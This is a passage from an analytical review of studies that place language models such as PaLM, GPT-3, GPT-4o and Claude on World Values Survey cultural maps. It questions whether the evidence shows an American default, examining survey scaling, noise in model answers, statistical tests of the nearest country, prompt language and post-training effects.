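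The secular questions don't all separate Western countries equally well. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), an audit of the personal advice that chatbots give, reports World Values Survey averages for ten countries on a common scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Germany scores 4.06 and the United States 3.28 on the importance of religion, but on the survey's question 45 they score 2.35 and 2.10.

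The audit treats question 45 as a measure of attitudes to divorce. But Johnson's thesis, which lists the survey's wording, identifies it as the map's question on whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. If the averages come from that question, Germans and Americans differ little on respect for authority, and the gap between them on religion is three times as large. In the formula above, an equally extreme answer from a model would then count three times as much on religion as on authority.

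Claude also takes sides less openly on religion and abortion. In Pourdavood's advice test, a second copy of Claude sorted the replies by how they argued. Of the replies on gender and the family, 80 percent clearly recommended one side, compared with 59 percent on tolerance, 18 percent on religion, and 13 percent on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

Most of the remaining replies on moral questions set out several views but still leaned towards one. A user who asks Claude about abortion therefore gets a softer version of its position than the survey format produces. The difference between an American and a Danish default may be hard to notice in such a conversation, even if it is clear in the survey scores.

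### Questions chosen to expose an American default

Johnson developed her World Values Benchmark with this problem in mind during an internship at Google in 2022, and published it in her 2026 thesis. She started from the ten map questions and added others that correlate strongly with the two axes. She also looked for questions on which the United States differs sharply from peer nations. The benchmark includes questions about belief in heaven and hell, attendance at religious services, gender roles, and whether people would object to immigrants or homosexuals as neighbours.

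Johnson tested LaMDA and PaLM, two Google models that the company has since retired. The published results come from two sizes of PaLM. For each question, Johnson wrote six to twenty English paraphrases, recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer, and averaged the results.

PaLM was biased towards certain answers, such as "very important", whatever the question was. To correct for this, Johnson divided each answer's probability by the probability that the model gave the same answer without a substantive question, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "very important" a probability of 60 percent when asked about religion and 75 percent without a question, and gives "not very important" 40 percent and 25 percent. The ratios are 0.8 and 1.6, which rescale to 33 and 67 percent, so the model's more likely answer changes from "very important" to "not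 very important".

The comparison countries included the United States, Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands, but not Germany or any Nordic country. Four questions get a detailed report:

| Question | Countries closest to PaLM | Countries further away |
|---|---|---|
| Do you believe in hell? | United States | Netherlands, the furthest |
| Is freedom or security more important? | United States | Countries that put more weight on security |
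| Is abortion justifiable? | United States | Netherlands, Nigeria |
| Would you object to homosexual neighbours? | Russia, Vietnam | Netherlands, the furthest |

PaLM leaned towards calling abortion unjustifiable, whereas Claude's secular score suggests the opposite on religion and abortion. Johnson warns that a model and people can give similar answers for different reasons. Her main measure of distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also adds some uncertainty. It sums P × ln(P/Q) over the answers, where P is the share of people who chose an answer and Q is the model's probability for it.

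This measure rises sharply when a model gives almost no weight to an answer many people choose. On abortion, the larger PaLM gave "always justifiable" 0.5 percent, while 12 percent of French respondents chose it. That one answer adds 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.005) = 0.38 to the distance from France. A country with few people at the permissive end can therefore be closer to the model, even if its opinions in the middle of the scale fit no better.

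The homosexuality result is harder to use because the thesis describes it in three different ways. In the item report, PaLM is closest to Russia and Vietnam. In the summary, its answers to tolerance questions lean towards southern or northern Europe. In the discussion, attitudes to homosexuality are among the subjects on which it leans strongly towards the United States. The first description at least refers to a chart of measured distances.

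When Johnson combined the ten map questions, PaLM was closest to Spain and Luxembourg. She attributes the difference from the results on individual questions to America's mixed profile, which is traditional on religion and authority but strong on self-expression. That doesn't quite explain the difference, because abortion and religion both belong to the secular axis, so a model that matched Americans on both should score low on it. Either the other questions on that axis or the correction raised PaLM's score.

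With a single wording per question and no correction, the larger PaLM scored 0.35 on the secular axis and the smaller one 0.29. With paraphrases and the correction, both scored 0.7754. Two models of such different sizes seem unlikely to agree to four decimal places unless the procedure largely determines the result. One passage of the thesis also describes replacing the model's built-in preferences with averages from the human survey, which would draw any model towards the human average. The results for individual questions went through the same correction, so they are also less certain than they appear in the chart.

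Freedom versus security may be the most interesting of the four questions, because Americans hold the more extreme position on it. In the survey's seventh wave, 69.5 percent of Americans and 51.2 percent of Australians put freedom first. The midpoint is about 60 percent, so a model that chooses freedom more often than that, or even every time, is closer to Americans than to Australians. Johnson reports that both versions of PaLM weighted freedom heavily.

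A model that values tolerance more than the average American does lands beside northern Europe, but one that places more value on liberty can land beside the United States. Whether models appear to hold American values by default may therefore depend on how many questions a questionnaire includes on each topic.

### What GPT-3 did with other countries' texts

The same difference is sharper on guns, which are one of the examples behind the claim that a language model had an "American accent". In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) revisit experiments they ran on GPT-3 in 2021 and first described in a 2022 preprint. The model had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The researchers asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical passages from several countries, then checked whether the summaries preserved the values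 in the originals.

One text was a passage of Australian firearms policy written after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. It calls gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of six summaries kept this idea reasonably well, and one blamed the Greens party. The last warned of confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill.

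The French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir criticised men who want a woman to resist before she submits. Six of nine summaries of the passage changed its meaning, and one turned it into dating advice about women preferring dangerous men. In a 2015 speech, the German chancellor Angela Merkel based the treatment of refugees on the country's constitution. Ten of about twenty summaries weakened or displaced that commitment, including one that called for limits on immigration. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO texts preserved the original values better, perhaps because many governments had already negotiated the wording.

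The team called the accent American because English made up 93 percent of GPT-3's training text, much of it from American sources, and because the changes seemed to lean towards individual rights, personal choice, market logic and suspicion of government. The researchers compared the changes with survey data where they could. For instance, 28.3 percent of Americans said they had carried a knife, gun or other weapon for security, compared with 4.7 percent of Australians.

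GPT-3's gun summary sounds like American politics rather than Australian politics, but it gives one side of the American argument, not the average American's view. In a 2019 poll that Johnson and colleagues cite, 47 percent of Americans put the right to own guns above controlling ownership. The share was 81 percent among Republicans and 21 percent among Democrats. GPT-3 produced the summary in one of six attempts.

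The German case is weaker. The paper reports that 32 percent of Americans believed immigration increases unemployment, and that 49.9 percent of Germans disagreed. This compares agreement in one country with disagreement in the other, so it doesn't show how far apart the two countries are. Many Germans also wanted less immigration in 2015, so a summary that calls for limits could have reflected their view.

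The choice of texts also limits the conclusion. The team looked for values that might clash with mainstream American ones, so any change GPT-3 made was more likely to look American. Summaries of American texts with a clear position would have been a useful check, because if GPT-3 had altered those just as often, some of the "accent" would have been ordinary error. The researchers describe their examples as illustrative, not statistically representative, and their work is best read as an early demonstration that American political language could surface in answers about other countries.

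### Advice about family and work

In an April 2026 audit, Jeripity Venkata tested much newer models on individual choice versus family duty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received ten personal dilemmas. In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career after the wedding. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support. Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

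The advice strongly favoured personal choice. One of the two judges also rated the replies about 4.6 out of 5 for autonomy and 2.77 for family orientation. Compared with survey averages from the users' countries, the advice was most individualist on women's careers (1.85 points higher), arranged marriage (1.78) and unhappy marriages (1.44).

The models' advice about work was more cautious. When a user was sure that a manager had made a harmful mistake, the advice scored 0.26 points below the survey averages, meaning it was more deferential. The popular image of American individualism would suggest speaking up. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned this tone from human-resources guides and management forums, which is plausible but untested. Luther and Brown found the models closest to the United States on a questionnaire largely about work, so it would be useful to know whether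 those models would also advise deferring to a boss.

The audit can show that the models' advice is more individualist than public opinion in Nigeria or India. It can't separate "American" from "Western", mainly because it counts English prompts that name no country as the American condition. Those 30 replies, out of 840, are the models' default answers in English, and no prompt includes the words "I am from the United States". The audit therefore assumes that the default is American without testing it.

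Germany is the only other Western country, and the results for the two are almost identical:

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Survey average, 1 to 5 | 3.52 | 3.38 |
| Advice, English, no country named | 4.23 | Not a separate condition |
| Advice, German, no country named | Not a separate condition | 4.10 |
| Advice, English, user says "I am from Germany" | Not a separate condition | 4.40 |
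| Advice minus survey, averaged over dilemmas | about +0.65 | +0.68 |

The American figure in the last row is the average score of 4.23 minus the survey averages for the ten dilemmas. By this measure, the models are more individualist than Americans and Germans by about the same amount. They also gave slightly more individualist advice to people who said they were German than to people who named no country. These results give no sign that the models' default advice fits one country better than the other.

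Even these differences need caution, because the survey scores and the advice scores probably use different scales. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on two of the survey questions. According to the paper, the Japanese average reached the end of the answer scale, but that would require every Japanese respondent to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the rescaling gave the most individualist country a 5 and the most collectivist a 1.

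A survey score would then show a country's rank-like position among other countries, while the judges scored advice against a fixed idea of individualism, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful distance. Some survey questions also seem to be mislabelled. Question 45 is one, and another is the question on obedience, which is number 31 in the audit but number 17 in Johnson's list.

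Comparing replies with one another doesn't depend on the survey, and a small extension of that comparison could answer the question. Each model would get the same ten dilemmas in English four times, once with no country mentioned and once each with "I am from the United States", "I am from Sweden" and "I am from Britain". If only the American label left the advice unchanged, that would suggest the model defaults to American views on family and work. If all three labels left it unchanged, the dilemmas would not be sensitive enough to tell Western countries apart.

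## How firmly can a study name the nearest country?

Naming a model's nearest country takes more precision than calling the model Western. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o is 4.10 units from Jordan, while Sweden and the United States may be about 0.50 apart. An error of half a unit would leave GPT-4o far from Jordan but could easily change which Western country is nearest. Errors of that size can come from the model's answers, the choice of questions, the survey format and the human data.

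### How much the answers vary

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much their twelve models' answers to the ten map questions vary. They first asked each question ten times in the same words, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. They then asked it in 30 wordings, each with a different introductory sentence. Ten of these sentences were neutral, ten friendly and ten combative. In one combative version, they told the model to answer "directly and decisively".

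For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. For GPT-4o on abortion, the three values are 1.03, 0.98 and 1.46 points on the ten-point scale, which gives a ratio of 1.38. A ratio above 1 means the noise in a single answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

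The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42 percent) and above 2 for 14 of them. The other three of the 120 pairs have no ratio because the models refused to answer. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. The ratio exceeded 1 on six questions for GPT-4o and on two for GPT-4o-mini, so larger models were not always steadier.

| Question | Main axis | Median ratio | Models above 1 |
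|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Secular | 1.38 | 55% |
| Post-materialism | Self-expression | 1.18 | 50% |
| National pride | Secular | 1.05 | 64% |
| Trust | Self-expression | 0.96 | 42% |
| Importance of God | Secular | 0.95 | 42% |
| Happiness | Self-expression | 0.87 | 33% |
| Signing a petition | Self-expression | 0.81 | 50% |
| Homosexuality | Self-expression | 0.57 | 27% |
| Respect for authority | Secular | 0.42 | 33% |
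| Autonomy | Secular | 0.00 | 25% |

Two of the three least stable questions, abortion and national pride, belong to the secular axis, which most clearly separates the United States from northern Europe.

These ratios describe single answers, but a model's position on the map is an average over ten wordings. If the wordings shift GPT-4o's answer on abortion independently, averaging all ten reduces the 0.98 to 0.98 ÷ √10 = 0.31. For OpenAI's models, the ratio also includes some noise twice, because their output was partly random during the wording test as well.

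The ratio is probably too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded no random variation for this model because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a seed. They could have measured the variation by repeating the questions, as Pourdavood did with an earlier Claude model.

A low ratio also doesn't mean that a model resembles any population. Qwen2.5-3B's ratio stayed below 1 on every question, yet its answers are so secular that it falls outside the published map.

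### The spread between models is not the gap between countries

The "signal" in the ratio is the spread between models, so the ratio shows whether answers to a question distinguish one model from another. To name the nearest country, a researcher needs to know whether the noise is small compared with the gap between two countries.

On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers have a noise of 1.23 points, which is 0.57 times the models' spread of 2.16. That noise would be larger than a 1-point gap between two countries' averages, but only 0.31 times a 4-point gap. The same answers can therefore be too noisy to separate Sweden from Denmark but precise enough to separate Sweden from Egypt.

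The ratio can also make a clear result look poor. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, σ_culture would be close to zero, so even a little noise would produce a high ratio, even if the answer clearly favoured one country. The share of questions that fail to separate the United States from northern Europe could therefore be higher or lower than 42 percent. Finding it would require replacing σ_culture with the gap between the countries.

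Claude's answers on homosexuality also show why repeating one prompt isn't enough. In Pourdavood's survey, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 10 every time when asked for its own view. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to answer as a human respondent, was given 30 wordings of the question, and 25 of its answers differed from its answer to the first wording. The models and the instructions both differ, so it isn't clear which caused the difference in consistency. But identical answers to one wording are weak evidence that a model will give the same answer to another.

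### A blunter prompt makes models look more secular

Averaging over wordings doesn't remove an effect they all share, such as the effect of their tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models towards self-expression and secular values, and the combative tone raised their secular scores by 0.51.

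Because Americans are less secular than northern Europeans, a blunt prompt would tend to move a model that starts near the United States towards northern Europe. The average shift is about as large as the minimum distance between the United States and Sweden, although the true distance may be much larger. A study that uses only one tone can't show how much of its result comes from that tone.

Small changes in a question's wording also affect the result. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused the original wording. The median ratio for that question was 1.45, the highest of the ten. When they went back to asking how important God is, the median ratio fell to 0.95.

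### GPT-4o moved further than its distance from Finland

GPT-4o appears in both map studies, so its two positions offer a rough check on how precise a placement is. Nguyen and Ahmad put it at (3.66, 0.18) and give (3.35, 0.50) as the reference point from Tao and colleagues. Neither study works out what the gap means for the nearest country, but the distance formula gives

√[(3.66 − 3.35)² + (0.18 − 0.50)²] = 0.45.

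Finland was GPT-4o's nearest country, at a distance of 0.20, and the gap between the two placements is more than twice that distance.

If GPT-4o moved by 0.45 on the original map, its distance from Finland could grow from 0.20 to as much as 0.65. A country that was originally 1.10 away in the opposite direction could then be equally close, since 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. No country that started more than 1.10 away could become nearer than Finland. Some closer countries could, depending on their direction, but if a country lies well beyond Finland in the same direction, a move towards it would also leave GPT-4o near Finland. The United States was at least 0.45 away, so these figures are not enough to tell whether it could become the nearest.

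This check depends on the reference point, which Nguyen and Ahmad describe in one passage as the average position of the GPT models and in another as the position of GPT-4o. If it is GPT-4o's position, the 0.45 reflects differences between two measurements of the same model, including differences in how the two studies built their maps. If it is the average, GPT-4o could be 0.45 away from it even if both studies had measured the model perfectly.

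### Is Claude really closer to Germany than to the United States?

Pourdavood's ranking could depend on which questions were asked. Across 52 questions, Claude's answers correlated at 0.861 with Germany's and 0.769 with those of the United States. The 95 percent confidence interval for the German correlation runs from 0.769 to 0.918, so its lower end equals the US correlation.

Pourdavood doesn't test the difference between the two countries, but a rough test is easy to do by hand. It uses the Fisher transformation, which puts correlations on a scale where their errors have about the same size:

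z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)].

Germany's z is 1.297 and the United States' is 1.018, a difference of about 0.28. With 52 questions, each z has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(52 − 3) = 0.143. If the two correlations were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.143² + 0.143²) = 0.20. The difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, less than the roughly 2 that researchers usually require.

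But the two countries' correlations with Claude aren't independent, since both use the same 52 questions and the same answers from Claude. If Claude gives an unusual answer to one question, both correlations fall. A better test compares how closely each country matches Claude on each question, so that this shared variation cancels out.

The made-up example below shows how much difference this can make:

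| Question | Model's distance from Germany | Model's distance from the United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.75 | 2.05 | 0.30 |

The model is closer to Germany by a similar amount on every question, so the average difference of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.04 when we calculate it from the last column. If we treated the two columns of distances as independent, the standard error would be 0.92 and the difference would look like chance.

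For Claude, the gain depends on how closely the German and American averages correlate over the 52 questions. A standard formula for comparing two correlations that share a variable puts the difference between Claude's correlations with the two countries at 2.0 standard errors if the German and American averages correlate at 0.8, and at 2.7 if they correlate at 0.9. The same data could therefore support a real difference between the two countries, and someone could check this with the public replies and survey data.

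Even this test is too optimistic, for two reasons. Ten of the 55 questions concern religion and ten concern moral issues, and a country that matches Claude on one of these questions is likely to match it on several others, so the 52 questions contain less independent information than their number suggests. Germany also came first of 89 countries, and whichever country comes first has probably had some luck with the selection of questions.

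A fuller test would repeatedly draw new sets of questions and wordings from those available, rank the countries each time, and report how often each one came first. If Germany came first 40 percent of the time and New Zealand 30 percent, readers would see that the study had found a group of close countries rather than one clearly nearest country.

### Refusals remove the most useful questions

Models often decline to answer the questions that separate Western countries. Llama3.1-8B declined questions about abortion and homosexuality, and AceGPT-7B declined questions about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that safety training teaches models to avoid sensitive subjects. If so, a model trained to be more careful would be harder to place on the map.

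Without the questions on abortion and national pride, the secular axis would depend on those about God, autonomy and respect for authority. The ranking of Western countries could then change simply because the questions that best separate them are missing.

Filling in the missing answers creates new problems. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted a neutral value for AceGPT-7B's answer on national pride, the model landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe. They describe this value both as zero and as the midpoint of the scale, but these can differ. On a standardised scale, zero means an average answer. The midpoint of the four-option pride question is 2.5, but according to Daryani and colleagues the average respondent scores 1.55, with a standard deviation of 0.735. Using 2.5 would therefore make the model (2.5 − 1.55) ÷ 0.735 = 1.29 standard deviations less proud, and so more secular, than the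 average person.

Daryani and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving out the national pride question when the prompt names no country, since the question then has no clear meaning. But this leaves one fewer question on the secular axis.

Partial refusals are easier to miss. GPT-4o gave usable answers to 25 of 30 wordings of the question about God, and AceGPT-7B to only four. Those four answers were identical, so AceGPT-7B looks perfectly consistent across wordings. But when the researchers repeated one wording with different seeds, its five usable answers had a standard deviation of 4.67 on a ten-point scale.

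The definition of a refusal can also affect the result. Pourdavood counted any survey reply longer than 150 characters as a refusal, because a real answer should be short. This rule is sensible for most questions, but it would also discard a long reply that hedges and then picks a number.

### Does the survey format change the answer?

Most of these studies make the model choose a number or an option. *Break the Checkbox*, by Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, compared such forced choices with freer answers on questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire. Models matched human cultures better when they didn't have to choose from fixed options, and reordering the options led to inconsistent answers. A forced choice can therefore exaggerate a model's distance from every country, and could also change which country is closest.

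Turning free-text answers into numbers adds another source of error. In Pourdavood's advice test, the copy of Claude that rated the replies never gave more than 9 on a ten-point scale, so some of the difference between Claude's blunt survey answers and its milder advice may come from the rater.

In a different kind of test, Daryani and colleagues asked four models to estimate how "a population of adults" would answer, then asked the same about adults in 40 named countries. GPT-5.5's estimate for the unnamed population was closest to its estimates for Argentina (0.073), Uruguay (0.074) and the United States (0.102). For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the closest were Uruguay (0.051) and the United States (0.080). For Claude Opus 4.8, Argentina was closest and the United States wasn't among the top five.

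These results place the United States closer than Germany and the Netherlands to GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but the list included no Nordic country. They also compare the models' estimates with each other rather than with survey data, and the estimates for named countries were on average between 0.15 and 0.24 away from the latest surveys. A model can estimate that people in general answer like Americans without giving American answers when asked for its own view.

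*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this kind of research: that a model's cultural position stays the same when the format changes, that a match on some issues predicts a match on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. It found problems with all three, including large changes between formats and erratic responses to instructions about culture.

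The second assumption matters most for naming the nearest country. If closeness to Germany on ten questions doesn't predict closeness to Germany on other subjects, then "Germany" describes the model's answers to those questions rather than its values in general. This would help explain why GPT-4 can appear close to Australia on the map but close to Iran on a questionnaire about work.

### Prompt language

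Nguyen and Ahmad tested models only in English, even those designed for Chinese or Arabic speakers, so the models' positions may partly reflect the language of the questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports a broader test, with 332,640 answers across eleven languages. Native speakers corrected the translations, and each question had four prompt versions.

Changing the prompt language changed the answers, but naming a country brought them closer to that country's population than switching to its language did. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the country in English. The models also stayed close to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan across languages, so English prompts alone don't explain that closeness. But this finding concerns the four countries as a group and doesn't show that their order stays the same in every language.

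*Multilingual != Multicultural*, by Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, compares models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the views of populations to test for a bias towards the United States. Danish and Dutch are particularly useful because they are closely tied to countries in Protestant Europe. English could correspond to the United States, Britain, Australia or several other countries, so if a model's English answers match Americans' views, the language might have little to do with it.

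### How precise and how recent are the human data?

Sampling error in the surveys is usually a smaller problem than variation in the models' answers. The latest American survey had 2,596 respondents and New Zealand's had 1,057. If individual scores on each map axis have a standard deviation of about 1 before rescaling, the typical error in a country's position is

√(1.81² + 1.61²) ÷ √(number of respondents).

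This gives an error of about 0.05 for the United States and 0.07 for New Zealand. The true errors may be larger because the surveys aren't simple random samples, but averaging several waves reduces them. An error of this size could change whether Finland (0.20 away) or Andorra (0.21 away) is nearer to GPT-4o, but it is small compared with the 0.45 between GPT-4o's two positions.

The age of the surveys may matter more. In the data that Daryani and colleagues used, the countries' latest interviews come from different years: 2017 for the United States, 2018 for Germany, and 2020 for Canada and New Zealand. Their own tests used 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are nearly a decade newer than the American interviews.

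A study of 40 countries found that only four had changed little over roughly two decades. New Zealand's path was 0.141 units long per decade, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. For half of the countries, including the United States, Australia and New Zealand, the study couldn't classify the path as clearly straight, reversing or stable. Researchers therefore can't safely extend the American path beyond 2017 to estimate where Americans are now.

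Newer surveys could also change how extreme the models look. For example, the highest national average on accepting homosexuality may have moved closer to Claude's 10 since the interviews. But the models' information about countries may also be outdated. When the researchers named a country, the models' estimates best matched surveys older than the latest one, by averages ranging from 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7.0 years (Claude). The models' default answers, given without a named country, may not have the same lag.

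How the map is scored can change the positions of countries as well as models. Daryani and colleagues split the question on which qualities children should learn into four items and gave all eight items on the secular axis equal weight. That question therefore makes up half of the axis, while God, abortion, national pride and respect for authority count for an eighth each. In the ten-item version, the same child qualities together make up one of the axis's five items.

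Suppose a model always chooses independence and determination, and never religious faith or obedience. Given the published means and standard deviations, it would score 1.01, 1.32, 0.83 and 0.78 on the four parts. Together these add 3.94 ÷ 8 = 0.49 to its secular score, which is more than the average country's total distance from the centre. A religious country whose parents value independence would also look more secular on this map than on one that gives more weight to questions about God and abortion, so the two maps could rank Western countries differently.

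### The Western match holds, but the order of countries does not

The table applies the rough test used for Germany and the United States to other countries in Pourdavood's ranking. It again treats the correlations as independent and assumes 52 questions for every country, although Sweden and some others may have fewer.

| Countries compared | Correlations with Claude | Difference in z | Number of standard errors |
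|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Netherlands | 0.861 and 0.846 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Sweden and the United States | 0.800 and 0.769 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Germany and Sweden | 0.861 and 0.800 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Germany and the United States | 0.861 and 0.769 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| The United States and Libya | 0.769 and 0.284 | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| Germany and Libya | 0.861 and 0.284 | 1.01 | 5.0 |

Even this crude test shows that Claude's answers are much closer to Germans' or Americans' than to Libyans'. The lean towards self-expression is just as robust. Despite the noise in individual answers, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fall in the self-expression half under neutral wording.

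The test can't establish an order among the Western countries. Sweden is ahead of the United States by only 0.4 standard errors, a difference that another set of questions could easily reverse. A paired test might confirm that Claude is closer to Germany than to the United States, but separating Germany from the Netherlands would be much harder. The answer could still change with the prompt's tone or the map's scoring.

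## Why do models from American, French and Chinese companies land in the same part of the map?

The lean towards self-expression is still visible despite measurement noise, and it doesn't depend on where a model's developer is based. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, France's Mistral-7B has the same self-expression score as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and China's Yi-6B is close behind. But the ten models on that map are spread over 5.68 units on the secular axis, so the question is why they share one half of the map rather than one spot.

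There are four main explanations, and each implies something a test could find:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| English-language text sets the default | Models that learned mainly from other languages land elsewhere |
| Post-training sets it | The same model gives different answers before and after |
| Written principles set it | Models trained on such principles stand apart from the rest |
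| The survey format creates it | Free answers land elsewhere, and any model given the questionnaire leans the same way |

More than one explanation could be right, since English text could cause the lean and post-training could strengthen it. Tao and colleagues suggested the English prompts, skewed training text and the values of an American development team as possible causes, but tested none of them.

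### Does English-language text set the default?

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from Chinese companies with ten from American ones. It used 19 World Values Survey questions on how justifiable various actions are, from divorce to the death penalty. It measured how closely each model's pattern of answers in Chinese matched that of 2,808 Chinese respondents, and its pattern in English that of 2,357 American respondents.

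Five models refused at least one question every time. The other fifteen all resembled Americans more than Chinese people, by an average of 0.30 on a similarity scale where a perfect match scores 1. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On average, the Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

This is evidence against the idea that a developer's home language decides where its model lands. It is only weak evidence that models are close to the United States in particular, because a model close to Germany or Sweden would probably also be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The training text could still matter. The companies don't publish their training data, but Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English, so Chinese models may have learned from a lot of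 it.

Nguyen and Ahmad also argue against the training-data explanation, because all three Qwen models they tested fall in the self-expression half of the map despite heavy training on Chinese text. But Chinese influence could show up on the secular axis. East Asian countries are among the most secular on the map, and the two smaller Qwen models are by far the most secular of the ten models. The largest Qwen model is slightly below the middle of that axis, so the pattern isn't consistent even within one company.

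The researchers' other test was AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. With a neutral value in place of its missing answer on national pride, it landed at about (0.5, 1.5), with no Arab country nearby. The researchers take this as evidence against the training-data explanation. But AceGPT's self-expression score of 0.5 is lower than those of all ten placed models, as would be expected if the explanation were right. Its answers were also among the noisiest in the study, so the result is weak evidence either way.

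Talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931, is better evidence that training text matters. It was the only one of The Economist's 25 models outside the self-expression half. According to excerpts in *More biases of AI models* (2026), a Why Evolution Is True blog post about the test, Talkie answered that God was extremely important and that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Its answers also showed a stronger belief in law and order than those of any of the leading commercial models. Il Post adds that Talkie was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

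Talkie's pride in Great Britain suggests that much of its text was British. If so, the English language itself doesn't produce the lean, and what people were writing in English matters more. Modern web text comes from richer and less religious societies than 1920s text does. Talkie's post-training may also differ from that of commercial models, so its text may not explain the whole difference.

Hannah Waight of the University of Oregon and her co-authors put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. They found that the less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. This also suggests that models absorb attitudes from text, although support for a government is different from attitudes to religion or tolerance.

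### What changes when developers post-train a model?

The most direct comparison is in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, which tested two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and four assistants built on them. A base model has learned only to predict text. The researchers used 245 questions that people in all seven comparison countries had answered. For Llama 2, the table shows how much closer the model was to the United States than to each other country, in percentage points of similarity:

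| Compared with | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Germany | No significant change | No significant change |
| Australia | No significant change | No significant change |

Post-training therefore moved these models towards the West, but not towards the United States in particular. The results were similar for all the assistants, even though Meta used human ratings for Llama 2 Chat and the other three teams used ratings from GPT-4. Germany was the only country included from Protestant Europe, so a shift towards or away from the Nordic countries could have gone unnoticed.

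The study also examined the reward model behind Starling, one of the four assistants. A reward model scores answers during post-training. On questions such as which country has the best flag, this one scored the United States above 99.4 percent of other countries, and its ranking of 21 countries correlated at 0.926 with a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans. But Starling itself ranked countries much as its base model did, so a bias in the reward model doesn't necessarily carry over to the finished model on subjects that the training examples don't cover.

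Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed a newer model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the three stages that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. At each stage, the model had to predict how respondents from 12 countries had answered the World Values Survey, based on short descriptions of them. The results therefore don't show its default answers, but they do show how varied its answers were. A spread of 1 means that they varied as much as real people's:

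| Stage | Spread relative to humans | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference tuning | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, halved the spread of answers but barely improved accuracy. Part of the drop in spread could come from the prompts, because the base model was given plain text to complete, while later versions were prompted in a chat format. Still, the loss of variety would help explain the out-of-range answers in other studies.

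*Value Drifts* (2025) also finds that supervised tuning matters most. Supervised tuning sets a model's values, and later preference tuning on widely used datasets hardly changes them. Preference tuning could override those values when the researchers made the preferred and rejected answers differ sharply in the values they expressed. On this evidence, the people or models that write the example answers may have more influence than the trainers who pick their favourite answers, to whom the blog post attributes the lean.

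OpenAI's models give a weaker hint. GPT-3 already leaned towards self-expression but was near the world average on the secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, was much more secular and landed beside Sweden. Tao and colleagues suggest that the feedback caused the shift, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models. OpenAI had also already tuned the version of GPT-3 they tested to follow instructions, so it wasn't a pure base model.

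Post-training can push models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and tuned models on whether they put a person's own preference above a cultural norm. Tuning moved Llama strongly and Qwen mildly towards personal preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms.

Questionnaires may also be a poor way to detect such shifts. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measured the values of four pairs of base and tuned models with a 40-item questionnaire and a second method. The second method found a consistent effect of tuning across ten values, but the questionnaire often showed a different shift. The two measures correlated only weakly, averaging 0.318 before tuning and 0.339 after.

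None of these newer studies compares the default answers of a base model and its assistant version with those of real countries. The 2024 comparison is therefore still the best direct evidence, though it used small models that are now several generations old.

### Does Claude's constitution explain its answers?

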